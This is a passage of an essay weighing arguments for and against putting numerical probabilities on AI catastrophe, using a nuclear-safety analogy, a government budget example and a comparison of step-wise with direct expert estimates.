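Many people object to putting numbers on AI catastrophe at all. In Meyer's chapter *Discussion*, an imagined critic says that exact probabilities for unprecedented events "create false confidence in what amounts to educated speculation". The figure of 9.15 percent illustrates the problem, because it is the middle of a set of opinions that vary enormously, yet its decimals make it look like a measurement.

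Supporters of numerical estimates point to nuclear power. Reactor safety relied on cautious qualitative rules until 1975, when American regulators published the first systematic study of reactor accidents that used probabilities. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, which introduces SaferAI's nine models, proposes the same change for AI. The analogy is weaker for AI takeover than for cyberattacks. Engineers could count pump and valve failures, and researchers can count at least some cyberattacks, but nobody has a record of attempted takeovers.

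People who choose between interventions rely on assumptions about the size of their effects, even if they never write down a number. Suppose a government has €10 million for reducing AI risk and spends it on inspections instead of alignment research. If reducing risk is its only aim, it is acting as if the inspections reduce risk at least as much as the research would. It still makes this assumption if it refuses to estimate either effect, but the assumption is then harder to challenge.

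This reply is convincing, but its supporters sometimes want it to justify more than it does. The government's choice implies only that one effect is at least as large as the other. That is a reason to ask experts which effect is larger, or whether an effect exceeds a break-even value, and to publish the range of their answers, but not to publish a single probability of catastrophe.

A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* suggests that cybersecurity experts would estimate annual damage better if asked for it directly than if asked to estimate every step separately. The commenter may well be right, because a direct estimate avoids multiplying the errors of many steps. But an estimate of the total doesn't show how much a safeguard at one step would reduce it. Analysts could ask the same experts for both. If the step estimates multiply to €5 million and the direct estimate is €500 million,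 the graph is missing something or at least one of the estimates is wrong.
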